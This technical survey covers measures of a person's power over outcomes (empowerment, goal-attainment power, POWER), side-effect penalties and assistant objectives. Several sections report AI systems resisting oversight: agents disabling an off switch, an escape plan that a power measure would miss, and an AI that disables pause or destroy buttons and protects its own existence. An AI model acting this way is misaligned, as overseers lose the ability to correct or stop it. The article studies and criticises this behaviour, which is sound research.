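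The floor holds because the observer can guess that she wanted whichever goal she reached. The proof assumes that no course of events satisfies two goals, so the guess is never ambiguous, and it is right at least as often as she succeeds. She succeeds at a rate of at least c, since discounting and a higher exponent can only make c smaller. Fano's inequality then puts an upper limit on the observer's remaining uncertainty, and therefore a lower limit on goal revelation, which is the amount of uncertainty removed.

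Empowerment limits how much events can reveal about her goal. The goal affects the world only through her actions, so events can't reveal more about it than her actions convey to the world. Her actions can't convey more than her empowerment, which is the most that any way of acting could convey.

For example, in the faulty version of Room A, the second button gives outcome 2 only half the time. If the goals are outcomes 1 and 2, her average chance of success is 0.75, and the floor is 1 − h(0.75) = 0.189 bits. The observer considers both goals equally likely, so from the observer's point of view, she presses each button half the time. The outcome then carries 0.311 bits about her goal, slightly less than her empowerment of 0.322 bits.

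The guaranteed minimum for the other two quantities rises with goal-attainment power and reaches log₂ N when she can attain every goal with certainty. An AI system that raised her goal-attainment power would therefore also raise this minimum. The other two quantities guarantee no comparable minimum for goal-attainment power, as two constructed examples show.

In the toggle board example, a person is in a hall with four rooms around it and a board of seven switches. Each of her four goals is to enter a different room. She has three steps, and an AI system decides whether the doors or the switches work.

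If the switches work, she can flip any one of them or wait at each of the three steps. That allows 8³ = 512 histories, so her empowerment is 9 bits. But the doors don't open, so she can't reach any of her goals, and goal revelation is 0 because she keeps trying doors and nothing happens. If the doors work, she can enter any of the four rooms at any of the three steps, or stay in the hall. That allows 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 histories, so her empowerment is 3.70 bits. She can reach any of her goals with certainty, and goal revelation is at its maximum of 2 bits. A system that maximised her empowerment would still make the switches work instead of the doors, and the gap in empowerment grows without limit as switches are added.

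The switches still score higher than working doors if we count final states instead of histories. She can leave the board in 64 settings (6 bits), but with working doors she can end up in only five places (2.32 bits). A sensor that registered only her location would fix the problem, because the switches would then give her 0 bits.

Goal-attainment power is higher for the doors here because the modeller listed four rooms as the goals. If every state of the model counts as a goal, as Heitzig and Potham suggested in 2026, and we ignore discounting, she again has 6 bits of power with the switches and 2.32 with the doors. The toggle board is therefore as much a reason to be wary of long lists of trivial goals as an argument against empowerment.

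**The scrambled interface.** A person has two goals and a button for each. When the buttons work properly, she gets what she wants 90% of the time. The other 10% of the time, the same failure occurs whichever button she pressed. Goal revelation is 0.9 bits and the floor is 0.531. Then someone swaps the wires without telling her. Each button now brings about the other goal 90% of the time, so she never gets what she wants. An observer still learns as much about her goal as before, so goal revelation stays at 0.9 bits, but the floor falls to 0.

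The swap does no harm to someone who notices it, because she can press the other button. Empowerment and POWER don't change even if she doesn't notice, because they measure what a perfectly informed agent could do. Her loss shows up only in a measure that models which button she would actually press. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues mention that Siddharth Reddy and co-authors had met a related problem with assistive interfaces, where shuffling the keys doesn't change the information that commands carry about their results. Reddy and co-authors' solution assumed that people give noisier commands through a confusing interface. Goal-attainment power doesn't require that assumption, but it does require a correct prediction of which button she would press.

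### How often the measures pick the same state

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 1,000 randomly generated environments with 50 states each. In every state, a person chose once among eight actions, and each action led to one of five outcomes with randomly drawn probabilities. Each outcome was a possible goal, and the person always chose the action most likely to lead to the outcome she wanted.

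The inequalities held in all 50,000 states, as they had to. Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 and the floor 0.274. Empowerment and goal revelation were highest in the same state in 57.8% of the environments, and goal revelation and the floor in 41.8%. With 50 states to choose from, two unrelated measures would agree on the best state only 2% of the time, so the researchers understate the agreement when they compare the 41.8% to a coin flip. The disagreements were mostly small, and the state with the highest floor was on average at the 96th percentile for goal revelation.

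The measures would probably agree less in practice than these figures suggest. Nothing was scrambled, and no outcome was irrelevant to the person's goals, so neither failure could occur. Agreement also fell as the researchers added actions and outcomes. The rank correlation between empowerment and goal revelation dropped from 0.86 with four actions and three outcomes to 0.70 with twelve actions and eight outcomes.

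In the simulation, goal-attainment power averaged 1.228 bits, about twice the average empowerment. This is consistent with the inequalities, which put only the floor of goal-attainment power below empowerment. Goal-attainment power itself can be higher, and Heitzig and Potham proved in 2026 that it is never lower than empowerment if there is only one step, every outcome is a goal, the exponent is 1 and the person always takes the best action.

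Empowerment is never greater than goal-attainment power. To prove this, take the highest probability with which she could bring about each outcome, and let Z be the sum of these probabilities. Her goal-attainment power is log₂ Z. Dividing each probability by Z gives a reference distribution over outcomes. No action makes any outcome more than Z times as likely as it is under this distribution, so no action diverges from it by more than log₂ Z bits. The information that a mixture of actions carries is at most the average divergence of its actions from any fixed distribution, so empowerment is at most log₂ Z. In the faulty room, Z is 1 + ½, so goal-attainment power is 0.585 bits, above the empowerment of 0.322 and well above the floor of 0.189.

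If any of these conditions fails, goal-attainment power can drop below empowerment. With an exponent of 2, Room B has 0 bits of goal-attainment power and 1 bit of empowerment. An occupant of Room A who sometimes presses the wrong button has less than 1 bit of goal-attainment power, but her empowerment is still 1 bit. For higher exponents, Heitzig and Potham proved a bound on a modified version of empowerment, which Heitzig and Potham had already described in 2025:

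$$\mathfrak{E}^{\zeta}=\max_{p(a)}\left[I(A;S')-(\zeta-1)\,H(S'\mid A)\right]$$

The subtracted term penalizes outcomes that remain uncertain once the action is known. With an exponent of 2, Room B's score becomes 1 − 1 = 0 bits and Room A's stays at 1 bit. These scores equal the rooms' goal-attainment power, so in this example the two measures differ only in how they treat noise. Heitzig and Potham conjecture that similar bounds hold over many steps but haven't proved it.

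### Objections to all the measures

A reader of Harris's work objected that every decision closes off some possibilities, so a person's options can only shrink and a newborn should have more power than an adult. Harris agreed with the reasoning. The argument holds for a perfect agent that doesn't discount the future, since every possibility open to an adult was once open to her as a newborn.

Discounting weakens the objection. If an adult can do now what a newborn must wait 20 years to do, a yearly discount factor of 0.95 reduces the newborn's score for that goal to 36% of the adult's. The better answer is that a newborn can't choose among all those futures. Suppose she might end up in any of 100 careers, each with a probability of 1% regardless of which one she wanted. With an exponent of 2, her goal-attainment power over careers is log₂(100 × 0.01²) = −6.6 bits. An adult with an 80% chance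 of entering each of five careers, if she tried, has 1.7 bits. However, this answer requires a strange model, one of what a newborn would do if she wanted to be an electrician.

After a talk by Turner, Rob Miles asked whether an AI system confined to a box, but with a good plan for getting out, already has the power it will have outside. Turner called this the big issue with using optimal value. An agent with consistent beliefs doesn't expect to gain power, and only surprises change its score. A measure for perfect agents may therefore give little warning of an escape, because a patient system's score was already high before it left the box.

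Average optimal value counts actions even if nobody could find them. In the talk, Turner gave the example of a person facing a dozen soldiers who are about to shoot her. Some strange series of twitches might disable the soldiers when they see it, much as flashing lights can trigger epileptic seizures. A perfect agent would know the series, so the person's average optimal value stays high even though she is about to die.

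Suppose someone has one try at opening a safe, and only one of 10,000 codes works. A perfect agent can leave the safe open or closed, just as it can leave a lamp on or off, so the basic formula for empowerment gives 1 bit for both the safe and the lamp. POWER doesn't distinguish them either. But a person who doesn't know the code has practically no power to open the safe. If the goals are "open" and "closed", her goal-attainment power is about 0 bits, and telling her the code raises it to 1 bit.

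Turner's solution resembles his variant of POWER for imperfect agents, with a learning algorithm of roughly human ability supplying the policies. Ben Pace, another member of the audience, asked how anyone could tell which solutions a human would find. Turner suggested limiting the algorithm's data or search time, but said he had no clean answer yet. Daniel Filan objected that a trained system, such as one that plays Atari games, has no obvious place to insert a new goal, so it is unclear what it would do with a different one. Turner replied that treating agents as if their goals were interchangeable is still a useful abstraction. That may be enough for thinking about power, but measuring a particular system's power requires a procedure.

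**Goals nobody has.** An audience member, habryka, pointed out that the results depend on how the goals are weighted. Turner answered that in a system with finitely many states, one can treat all the states alike. This is neutral for a given list of states, but the train seats example shows that the results depend heavily on which states are listed.

Irrelevant goals can also hide a real gain in power. The reader who raised the point about newborns described a buyer, Fred, and a car seller who would both accept any price from $5,000 to $10,000. Fred publicly and irrevocably commits to paying no more than $5,000, so the seller's best response is to accept that price. Fred now has fewer options but gets a better deal. A measure that includes "buy the car for $7,000" and "buy the car for $8,000" as goals may show a loss of power, while one that includes only "buy the car for $5,000" shows a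 gain.

One could avoid averaging by using the person's actual goal. Oberman does this when a single number is needed, measuring how much of what the person originally wanted she can still get. But this requires knowing what she wants, and it brings back the problem of luck. An occupant of Room C who wants outcome 1 would score as high as she would in Room A, even though in Room A she could also have got a different outcome if she had changed her mind.

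## AI objectives that limit the AI's power or raise a person's

A designer who can measure power can build the measure into an AI system's objective. The designer might penalise the system for changing what it can do, or reward it for increasing what a person can do. Both approaches are meant to work without information about what the person wants.

### Penalties on the AI's own abilities

Turner imagines a robot that kicks a credit card under a fridge while crossing a room, because its designers never thought to penalise that. Nobody can list every such side effect in advance, but many of them leave the robot unable to do something it could have done before. A penalty on lost abilities might therefore cover them.

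Victoria Krakovna and colleagues developed a penalty of this kind in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018). They define the *reachability* of state y from state x as

$$R(x;y)=\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy π needs to get from x to y. Reachability is 1 if the robot is already in y and 0 if it can never get there. Heitzig and Potham later built their attainment probability in much the same way, but for a fallible person instead of a perfect robot. *Relative reachability* compares the state s that the robot has brought about with a baseline state b, and averages the losses over all states:

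$$d(s;b)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{y}\max\bigl(0,\;R(b;y)-R(s;y)\bigr)$$

Suppose a crate stands in the middle of a corridor. The robot can push it to the side and later move it back, or push it into a corner, where it stays for good. With γ = 0.9, and with the crate in the middle as the baseline, the reachability of each position is:

| Where the crate is | Middle | Side | Corner | Average loss |
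|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Side | 0.9 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.063 |
| Corner | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.633 |

The penalty for using the corner is ten times the penalty for using the side. If the penalty has a weight of 1, the robot uses the corner only when doing so yields at least 0.57 more reward than using the side.

*Attainable utility preservation*, which Turner introduced with Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli in 2020, uses a set of n auxiliary reward functions in place of states. The robot's reward for its task becomes

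$$R'(s,a)=R(s,a)-\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\bigr|$$

Here $Q_i(s,a)$ is the largest discounted reward of type i that the robot could collect after taking action a, ∅ stands for doing nothing, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Because of the absolute value, the formula penalizes gaining an ability as much as losing one.

This matters when someone is about to switch the robot off. If the robot does nothing, it is switched off and the crate stays in the middle. If it blocks the switch, it can still move the crate to the side or the corner, each with a value of 0.9. Relative reachability doesn't penalize blocking the switch, because the robot has lost nothing compared with the baseline. A penalty on changes in both directions would be 0.6, almost as much as the 0.67 for pushing the crate into the corner. In the 2020 experiments on small grid worlds, agents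 with the two-sided penalty accepted being switched off, while agents penalized only for losses disabled the switch.

The method worked even with randomly generated auxiliary rewards, and this puzzle led Turner to POWER. A plausible explanation is that breaking things and escaping shutdown change an agent's prospects for almost any goal. Turner and other colleagues later tested the method in larger worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, where it reduced side effects without making agents worse at their tasks.

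The choice of baseline causes problems. If the baseline is the starting state, the robot has a reason to prevent changes it should not interfere with, such as a diner eating a dish from a sushi conveyor belt. If the baseline is what would have happened had the robot never acted, a robot rewarded for taking a vase off a conveyor belt may collect the reward and then put the vase back to be smashed. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment avoids both problems, but doing nothing is a poor standard of harmlessness for a robot that is driving a car. The penalty also ignores any damage that affects none of the auxiliary goals. And because the penalty uses optimal values, as POWER does, it may be very small when a robot carries out an escape plan it already had.

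A more basic weakness is that the penalty covers only the robot's abilities. A robot that locks someone in a room and keeps the key incurs no penalty, because it can still open the door. Heitzig and Potham make this criticism of both methods, and it is one reason to measure the person's power instead.

### Helping people whose goals are unknown

In 2017 Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani proposed empowerment as a replacement for Isaac Asimov's fictional three laws of robotics, which tell a robot to protect people, obey them and preserve itself. Their robot would try to maintain the person's empowerment, the influence of the person's actions on the robot, and its own empowerment. These roughly correspond to the three laws, in that order, because an injured person can do less, a robot that ignores her is not under her influence, and a broken robot can do nothing. The match with obedience is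 loose, because a robot that always does the opposite of what she says is also under her influence. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) describe the proposal as conceptual and believe they were the first to make the idea work with real users.

Their users played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Most people find it very hard. A copilot program could see the lander's position and the player's recent commands but not the flags. Calculating empowerment was too slow for a live game, so as a substitute the researchers simulated ten random sequences of actions from each state and measured how widely the lander's final positions varied.

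Twenty people played 50 rounds with each of two copilots. Both copilots earned reward for successful landings, and one also earned a small bonus for the spread of final positions. Players landed successfully 17% of the time without the bonus and 33% with it. They also agreed more strongly that the copilot with the bonus made parts of the task easier (6.4 against 5.55 on a seven-point scale). They also reported more control over the lander with that copilot, but the difference was not significant after correction for the number of questions.

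The bonus helped because a slow, stable lander can still go in many directions. When the bonus was too large, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. Landing ends the game and removes all other options, so a copilot rewarded mostly for preserving options keeps the player from landing, which is the player's goal.

The spread of end states is also a crude substitute for empowerment, because it includes variation that nobody controls. If the outcomes in the three rooms are positions 1 to 4 on a line and the occupant presses buttons at random, the variance is 0.25 in Room A, 1.25 in Room B and 0 in Room C. Room B ranks highest because of its coins, as it did when we counted possible outcomes. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their substitute assumes equal noise everywhere, which is more reasonable for a lander than for people's lives.

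Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, wanted an assistant to learn by watching, without a simulator. They reward it for the entropy of the state of another agent, the leader, n steps later. In a world without noise, this entropy is the leader's effective empowerment. With noise, it has the same flaw as the spread. It is 2 bits for someone pressing buttons at random in Room B but only 1 bit in Room A.

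In one of their tests, the leader wanted an apple behind a door, and the assistant had to stand on a switch to hold the door open. It learned to do this if it looked far enough ahead. In another, the apple was at the end of a narrow passage and the leader needed no help. An assistant that looked only one step ahead blocked the entrance, because the leader would have few moves inside the passage. An assistant that looked further ahead didn't block it. Du and colleagues' method failed at least one test at each of the three horizons reported. At one step it left the passage clear but didn't open the door, at three it opened the door but blocked the passage, and at twelve it failed both.

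For larger worlds, Franzmeyer and colleagues used a measure that takes less computation, the entropy of the leader's next action. In a game where two agents must stand beside an apple together to pick it, an assistant trained to increase this entropy helped the leader about as much as one trained on the leader's own reward. In a game of tag, three assistants trained to increase the entropy protected the leader better than assistants trained on the leader's reward. The researchers suggest this is because the leader's reward changes only when another player catches the leader, while the entropy gives constant feedback.

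These results are encouraging, but an assistant that maximised the easily computed measure, the entropy of a person's next action, could score well by keeping her undecided. That entropy is near 0 when she knows exactly what she wants to do next and high when she can't decide.

In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), Vivek Myers and colleagues avoid rewarding mere randomness by rewarding the assistant for the person's effective empowerment. Neural networks estimate this empowerment, much as in EELMA, from how much the person's current action helps to predict later states.

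They tested the method only with simulated people. One test used a grid where blocks obstruct the person's path. With two blocks, Du and colleagues' method did as well as the new one and learned faster. With five or more, it did worse than an assistant that moved at random, while the new method still worked. The other test used Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, with a simulated partner that imitates human play. In a cramped kitchen, the new method scored 91, a random assistant 69, an assistant that inferred the partner's reward 39, and Du and colleagues' method 5. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the new method scored 8.4 and the others about 6 each.

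*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* also proves that, for long enough horizons, the square root of a person's effective empowerment is at most a constant times the reward she earns, averaged over the goals she might have. High empowerment therefore guarantees that she does fairly well on average. But the proof assumes that her possible goals cover all states evenly, so a particular setting of useless switches counts as much as entering a room she needs. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out the toggle board case, where the assistant makes the switches work and leaves the doors shut.

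Even for an ordinary person, having options can conflict with getting what she wants. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that has far fewer places to go on holiday after having a child. An assistant that protected the family's options would try to stop them from having children.

### Leaving the decisions to the programmer

Programming assistants often write too much, and a programmer who accepts a long suggestion may then have to fix a wrong assumption in the middle of it. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained language models to stop before the point where the programmer has a real choice to make.

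They start from a finished program and cut it off at a random place. A language model then estimates the probability of each possible continuation of the original text, one word-piece, or *token*, at a time. The training example is the longest continuation whose total probability stays above a threshold:

$$i^*=\max\left\{i:\ -\log_2 \hat\pi(\ell_{n+1:n+i}\mid \ell_{1:n})<\eta\right\}$$

Here ℓ is the text of the program, n is where the researchers cut it off, and π̂ is the model's estimate. With η = 0.32, the assistant learns to write only text that is at least 80% predictable. With η = 4, the minimum is about 6%.

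A predictable keystroke can convey only a little about the programmer's intentions. Mutual information can't exceed entropy, so when the entropy of her next token is low, her effective empowerment at that step is also low, and she loses little if the assistant types it for her. But high entropy doesn't imply high empowerment, since her choice of a variable name may be hard to predict and still have almost no effect on what the program does. The method therefore removes steps where she has little influence, without checking that the remaining steps give her much.

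In simulations, a larger language model played the programmer and decided whether to accept each suggestion. A programmer based on Llama 3.3 70B solved 28% of 554 competition problems with the trained assistant, which was based on Llama 3.1 8B. It solved 17% with the same assistant before training, and 10% with one trained to always write the next 20 tokens. With a different model as the programmer, all three figures fell, to 18%, 6% and 7% respectively.

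The researchers then had 18 people try two assistants without telling them which was which. One was trained with η = 4, and the other was the untrained model limited to 20 tokens per suggestion.

| Result | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
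| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Multiplying the second and fourth rows shows that people accepted about 17 suggestions from the trained assistant and 21 from the untrained one. The improvement was that they had less to read and reject. The study doesn't show that they wrote better programs. It also didn't include an untrained assistant with equally short suggestions, so it can't separate the effect of stopping at the right place from the effect of stopping sooner. In the simulations with Llama 3.3 as the programmer, cutting off the untrained assistant's suggestions at 10 tokens raised its acceptance rate above the trained one's, but the pair solved fewer problems, which is some evidence that making suggestions shorter is not enough on its own.

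### Working out the goal instead

The main alternative is an *assistance game*, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016. The person and the AI both try to maximise the same reward, but only the person knows what it is. The AI learns about the reward from what the person does, and uses what it has learned so far to help.

Du and colleagues compared the approaches on a small grid where heavy blocks trap a simulated person, either in a corner or in the centre. A robot can move the blocks but isn't told which square she wants to reach. One version of the robot infers her goal from her steps, and another maximizes the number of different end states. The average step counts below exclude failed attempts.

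| Robot | Corner: success | Steps | Centre: success | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from 2 candidates, one of them right | 100% | 4.35 | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infers the goal from 2 candidates, both wrong | 92% | 4.51 | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers the goal, with every square a candidate | 90% | 4.35 | 50% | 2.27 |
| Raises empowerment | 100% | 5.24 | 100% | 4.8 |

Inferring the person's goal works best when the robot has a short, correct list of possible goals. When the list is long or wrong, the robot sometimes puts a block on the square she wants to reach. She then stops and waits beside the block, so the robot learns nothing more from her movements and never corrects its mistake. A robot that raises her empowerment would move the block simply because it is in her way.

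The comparison favours empowerment in one respect, because the person in this grid never has to give up options to reach her goal. Some goals, such as landing a spacecraft or having a child, do require giving up options, and an assistant then needs some idea of what she wants. An assistant that infers her goal can also finish the task for her, while one that raises her empowerment only makes it easier for her to do it herself. Which is better depends on whether she just wants the task done or wants to do it herself.

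Heitzig and Potham object that assistance games assume people have a single true utility function. They suggest a compromise that weights each goal in goal-attainment power by the AI's current belief that the person has it. Suppose an AI must send someone to Room A, where she can reliably get either of two outcomes but not outcome 3, or Room B, where she has a 50% chance of getting whichever of the four outcomes she wants. The AI believes with probability p that she wants outcome 3, and considers the other three equally likely. With an exponent of 2 on her chances of success, the weighted sum is 2(1 − p)/3 for Room A and 1/4 for Room B, so the AI chooses Room B once p exceeds 62.5%. An assistant that simply maximised her chance of success would choose Room B once p exceeded 25%, so under the compromise the AI must be more confident about her goal before it gives up Room A's reliability.

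Turner connects assistance games to side-effect penalties through a game in which the AI starts acting before it learns the objective. Until it learns the objective, its best strategy is to do well on average over the objectives people might plausibly reveal, so it has a reason to avoid making any of them impossible to achieve.

### Commitments and confirmations

Heitzig and Potham also work out what an AI would do if its only objective were to raise people's goal-attainment power. Their AI chooses action a with probability proportional to $2^{\beta Q(a)}$, where Q(a) is the long-term human power, in bits, that it expects from the action. With β = 1, an action worth one more bit is twice as likely. They avoid strict maximisation because the model may be wrong and the measure may omit something important. For a model with one person, they prove several results about the AI's behaviour, although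 some of the proofs assume strict maximisation. One result is that the AI limits the number of options it offers to someone who makes mistakes.

An objective that raises a person's power also leads the AI to make binding commitments. Suppose a person thinks that the AI might do anything it hasn't ruled out. Heitzig and Potham compare an AI that says nothing with one that first commits to what it was going to do anyway. The AI behaves the same either way, but after the commitment she predicts its behaviour correctly and can plan around it. Her chance of reaching each goal is therefore at least as high, and usually higher. For example, if the AI controls two unlabelled buttons, committing to what each one does has the same effect as labelling the buttons in Room A, which raises her power from −1 bit to 1 bit.

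The result holds only if the person is perfectly rational and the commitment can be made binding. If the AI's plans are too complicated to explain, Heitzig and Potham suggest that it could offer her a few buttons, each of which commits it to a different plan. The plans would be chosen so that most of her possible goals have at least one suitable plan. An AI that maximised ordinary empowerment would have no reason to do any of this, since empowerment doesn't depend on what she believes.

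The AI also asks for confirmation. Suppose someone wants either A or B and picks the wrong one with probability ε each time the AI asks. The AI acts once she has given the same answer k times in a row, and starts again if she contradicts herself. Each answer takes one step. Her attainment probability is then

$$C=\frac{\gamma^k(1-\epsilon)^k}{1-\gamma^k\left(1-(1-\epsilon)^k-\epsilon^k\right)}$$

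The numerator is the discounted chance that she gets it right in the first round. The denominator accounts for the rounds in which she contradicts herself. With a discount factor of 0.99 and an error rate of 10%, and with an exponent of 2 for her power, the results are:

| Matching answers required | Chance of ending up with the wrong thing | Attainment probability | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.891 | 0.67 bits |
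| 2 | 1.2% | 0.964 | 0.89 bits |
| 3 | 0.14% | 0.958 | 0.88 bits |
| 4 | 0.02% | 0.941 | 0.82 bits |

The best choice is an order and one confirmation. A second confirmation would prevent a few more mistakes, but the added delay would do more harm than those mistakes. For patient people the best k is roughly ln(1 − γ)/ln ε, so with a discount factor of 0.9999 the best choice would be an order and three confirmations.

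This calculation assumes that the AI's objective counts only her power at the moment it sets the rule, and that the AI must obey once she has confirmed. Without that obligation, an AI with an objective that included her future power would have a reason to stall, because she can still choose between A and B until it acts. Heitzig and Potham expect it to obey eventually, because she could attain neither goal if it never did. For a decision like having a child, the family would depend on the AI having committed in advance to obey.

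### The pause button and the destroy button

The most controversial result concerns an AI that controls whether its off switches work. A person has y bits of power while the AI runs and only x without its help. The AI can enable a pause button, or both a pause and a destroy button. Each working button adds one bit to her power, because she can choose whether to press it. At every step, the AI expects her to pause it with probability p and to destroy it with probability q.

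A working pause button gives her one bit all the time and takes away y − x bits for a fraction p of the time. Heitzig and Potham conclude that the AI enables it as long as p(y − x) is less than about 1. In their numerical example, where y is 100, x is 90 and the AI's discount factor is 0.99, the AI enables the pause button if p is below about 1 in 11. The condition for enabling the destroy button is much stricter because destruction is permanent. By their approximation, the AI enables that button only if q is below about 1 in 1,100, even when she never uses the pause button.

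The AI would actually be less permissive than this. In the proof, a state with y bits of power has the value $-y^{-a}$, where a measures how strongly the AI prefers steady power to power that fluctuates. But the objective defined earlier in the same paper gives that state the value $-2^{-ay}$, which makes a period of low power far more costly. If we repeat the calculation with this value and a = 1, the AI enables the pause button only if

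$$p<\frac{1}{\gamma\left(2^{\,y-x}-1\right)}$$

If a pause reduces her power by one bit, the AI always allows it. If the loss is three bits, the limit is about 1 in 7, and if it is ten, about 1 in 1,000. The limit for the destroy button in the same example falls to about 1 in 400,000. The published thresholds are nearly right only when a is close to 0. The AI still resists destruction more than a pause, but whether it allows a pause depends heavily on how much she relies on the AI. People who come to depend on such a system for nearly everything might no longer be able to pause it.

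This conflicts with human control because people want a destroy button mainly in case the AI goes wrong. The AI uses its own estimates of x, y, p and q to decide whether to keep the button working. If it overestimates its usefulness, it disables the button when people most need it, and evidence that they want to destroy it makes it more likely to disable the button. The AI may also be hard to stop by then. Heitzig and Potham note that an AI could gain more power than the people it helps, for example by doing research that only it can understand.

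They list protecting its own existence among the AI's likely behaviours, and admit that it might sometimes even refuse to be paused. They think it is unclear whether this is undesirable, because the AI would refuse only when refusing increases human power as the objective measures it. That argument depends on the measure and the AI's model being correct, and someone about to press the destroy button probably doubts one of them. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, who include Heitzig, are more cautious and don't claim that goal-attainment power, empowerment or goal revelation is a safe objective by itself.

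Attainable utility preservation penalises an AI for escaping shutdown, because escaping leaves it able to do more than if it had done nothing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed in 2017 that an AI in an assistance game has a reason to let a person switch it off if it is unsure what she wants, because her decision is evidence that its planned action would be bad for her. This reason weakens if the AI thinks she often makes mistakes. An AI that maximises goal-attainment power isn't trying to find out what she wants, so her decision doesn't give it the same reason to allow shutdown.

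Heitzig and Potham suggest using their measure as a constraint instead. The AI would pursue a person's inferred goals, but could take only actions it didn't expect to reduce human power in the long run. This constraint alone would not protect the destroy button, because the AI could still count its own destruction as a loss of human power. They also suggest making the AI assume that it may someday become corrupted and start to minimise human power. An AI that planned for this would have a reason to give people a destroy button that it could not later disable, though they haven't proved that it would.

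## Distributing power among several people and AI systems

An assistant that increases one person's power may reduce the power of people around her, but it doesn't have to, because power isn't always zero-sum. Tarsney gives the example of friends ordering a pizza to share. They all prefer mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so deferential that if anyone asked for something else, the rest would agree, so each of them has absolute power over the pizza. Tarsney thinks power must be at least partly rivalrous when people want different things and won't defer, because one person can get her way only if the others can't stop her.

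Goal-attainment power with an exponent of 2 quantifies this. Suppose there are four possible pizzas, and each of two friends is equally likely to want any of them.

| How they choose | First friend | Second friend |
|---|---|---|
| Each would defer to the other's request | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| A coin decides whose request counts | 0.64 bits | 0.64 bits |
| The first friend always decides | 2 bits | −2 bits |

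With the coin, a friend gets the pizza she wants if she wins the toss, or if she loses and the other friend wants the same one, so her chance is 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 5/8. If the first friend always decides, the second gets what she wants one time in four. The friends' total power is 1.3 bits with the coin and 0 bits if the first friend always decides, compared with 4 bits when each friend's score assumes that the other would give way. Their total power therefore depends on how they settle disagreements. The total of 4 bits is a little misleading, though, because they couldn't both succeed if they insisted on different pizzas.

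### POWER for a human and an AI

POWER is harder to define for two agents than for one. The best policy for each depends on what the other does, and there may be several pairs of policies in which each is the best response to the other. Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, avoided this problem by having a simulated human and a simulated AI learn in turn. (The second name is a forum user name.)

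1. They draw a pair of reward functions, one for the human and one for the AI.
2. The human learns the best policy for her reward function while the AI moves at random, as if nobody had built it yet.
3. They freeze her policy, and the AI learns the best policy for its own reward function against it.
4. They calculate how much reward each gets when both follow these policies, and average over many pairs of reward functions.

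The human's POWER in state s is then

$$\text{POWER}_H(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[V^{\pi_H}_{R_H}(s\mid \pi_A)-R_H(s)\right]$$

where $\pi_H$ is her frozen policy and $\pi_A$ is the AI's. It measures how well her old habits serve her once an AI has adapted to them. The AI's POWER has the same form, with the roles exchanged. The method gives the AI a large advantage, since she never gets to respond.

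In a small test, the human and the AI moved around a 3-by-3 grid. They could share a square, and the rewards depended on both their positions. When they always had the same reward function, their POWER was equal in every state. The human had slightly more POWER when the AI was in the centre and she was in a corner (0.921) than when their positions were reversed (0.914), because the AI made better use of its freedom of movement than she did.

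When the human's and the AI's reward functions were independent, the correlation between their POWER across states was about −0.5. States that gave the AI more POWER tended to give the human less, even though neither could obstruct the other. The correlation in POWER rose to zero only when their rewards had a correlation of about 0.2.

This conflict arose because the human's rewards depended partly on where the AI stood, so an AI that went wherever it liked spoiled arrangements she wanted. The experiment therefore shows that unrelated goals lead to conflict when each side cares what the other does. Such concern is probably common, but the experiment built it into the rewards.

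Harris and simonsdsuo then used a maze with 31 open squares, again with independent rewards, and added a rule that the two could not occupy the same square. The correlations in POWER were:

| Discount factor | Can share a square | Can't share a square |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| 0.99 | −0.32 | −0.45 |

The rule reduced conflict between short-sighted agents, because both had more options when they stayed apart, but increased it between far-sighted ones. A far-sighted AI had the most POWER when it was close enough to trap the human in a dead-end corridor. Trapping her presumably gave the AI more control over its rewards, which depended on her position. This advantage appeared quite abruptly once the discount factor rose above about 0.9.

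### Empowerment in groups

Extending empowerment to groups requires deciding how to treat other people's actions. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* treats them as noise. Suppose two neighbours share a lamp with two switches, and flipping either switch changes whether the lamp is on. If one neighbour leaves her switch alone, the other has 1 bit of empowerment over the lamp. If she is equally likely to flip it or leave it, he has 0 bits, because nobody can infer what he did from whether the lamp is on.

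As long as neither neighbour reacts to the other, their scores can't add up to more than 1 bit, the most the lamp can carry. Power over a shared result is therefore strictly rivalrous in this model. The pizza example is different because the friends respond to one another's requests.

A program calculates all the agents' empowerment together by adjusting each agent's mixture of actions in turn, holding the others fixed, until no agent could gain by changing its own mixture. Economists call this state a *Nash equilibrium*. Each agent then moves in whichever direction raises its own empowerment, or that of another agent it is meant to help.

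In one simulation, an elastic tendon joined the tips of two pendulums, each driven by its own motor. If one motor was much stronger, its pendulum swung upright and held the other down. If the motors were about equally strong, both pendulums could end up upright, but each generally had less empowerment than a dominant pendulum did. When one pendulum was controlled to raise the other's empowerment instead of its own, the other could swing upright even if its own motor was too weak to lift it alone.

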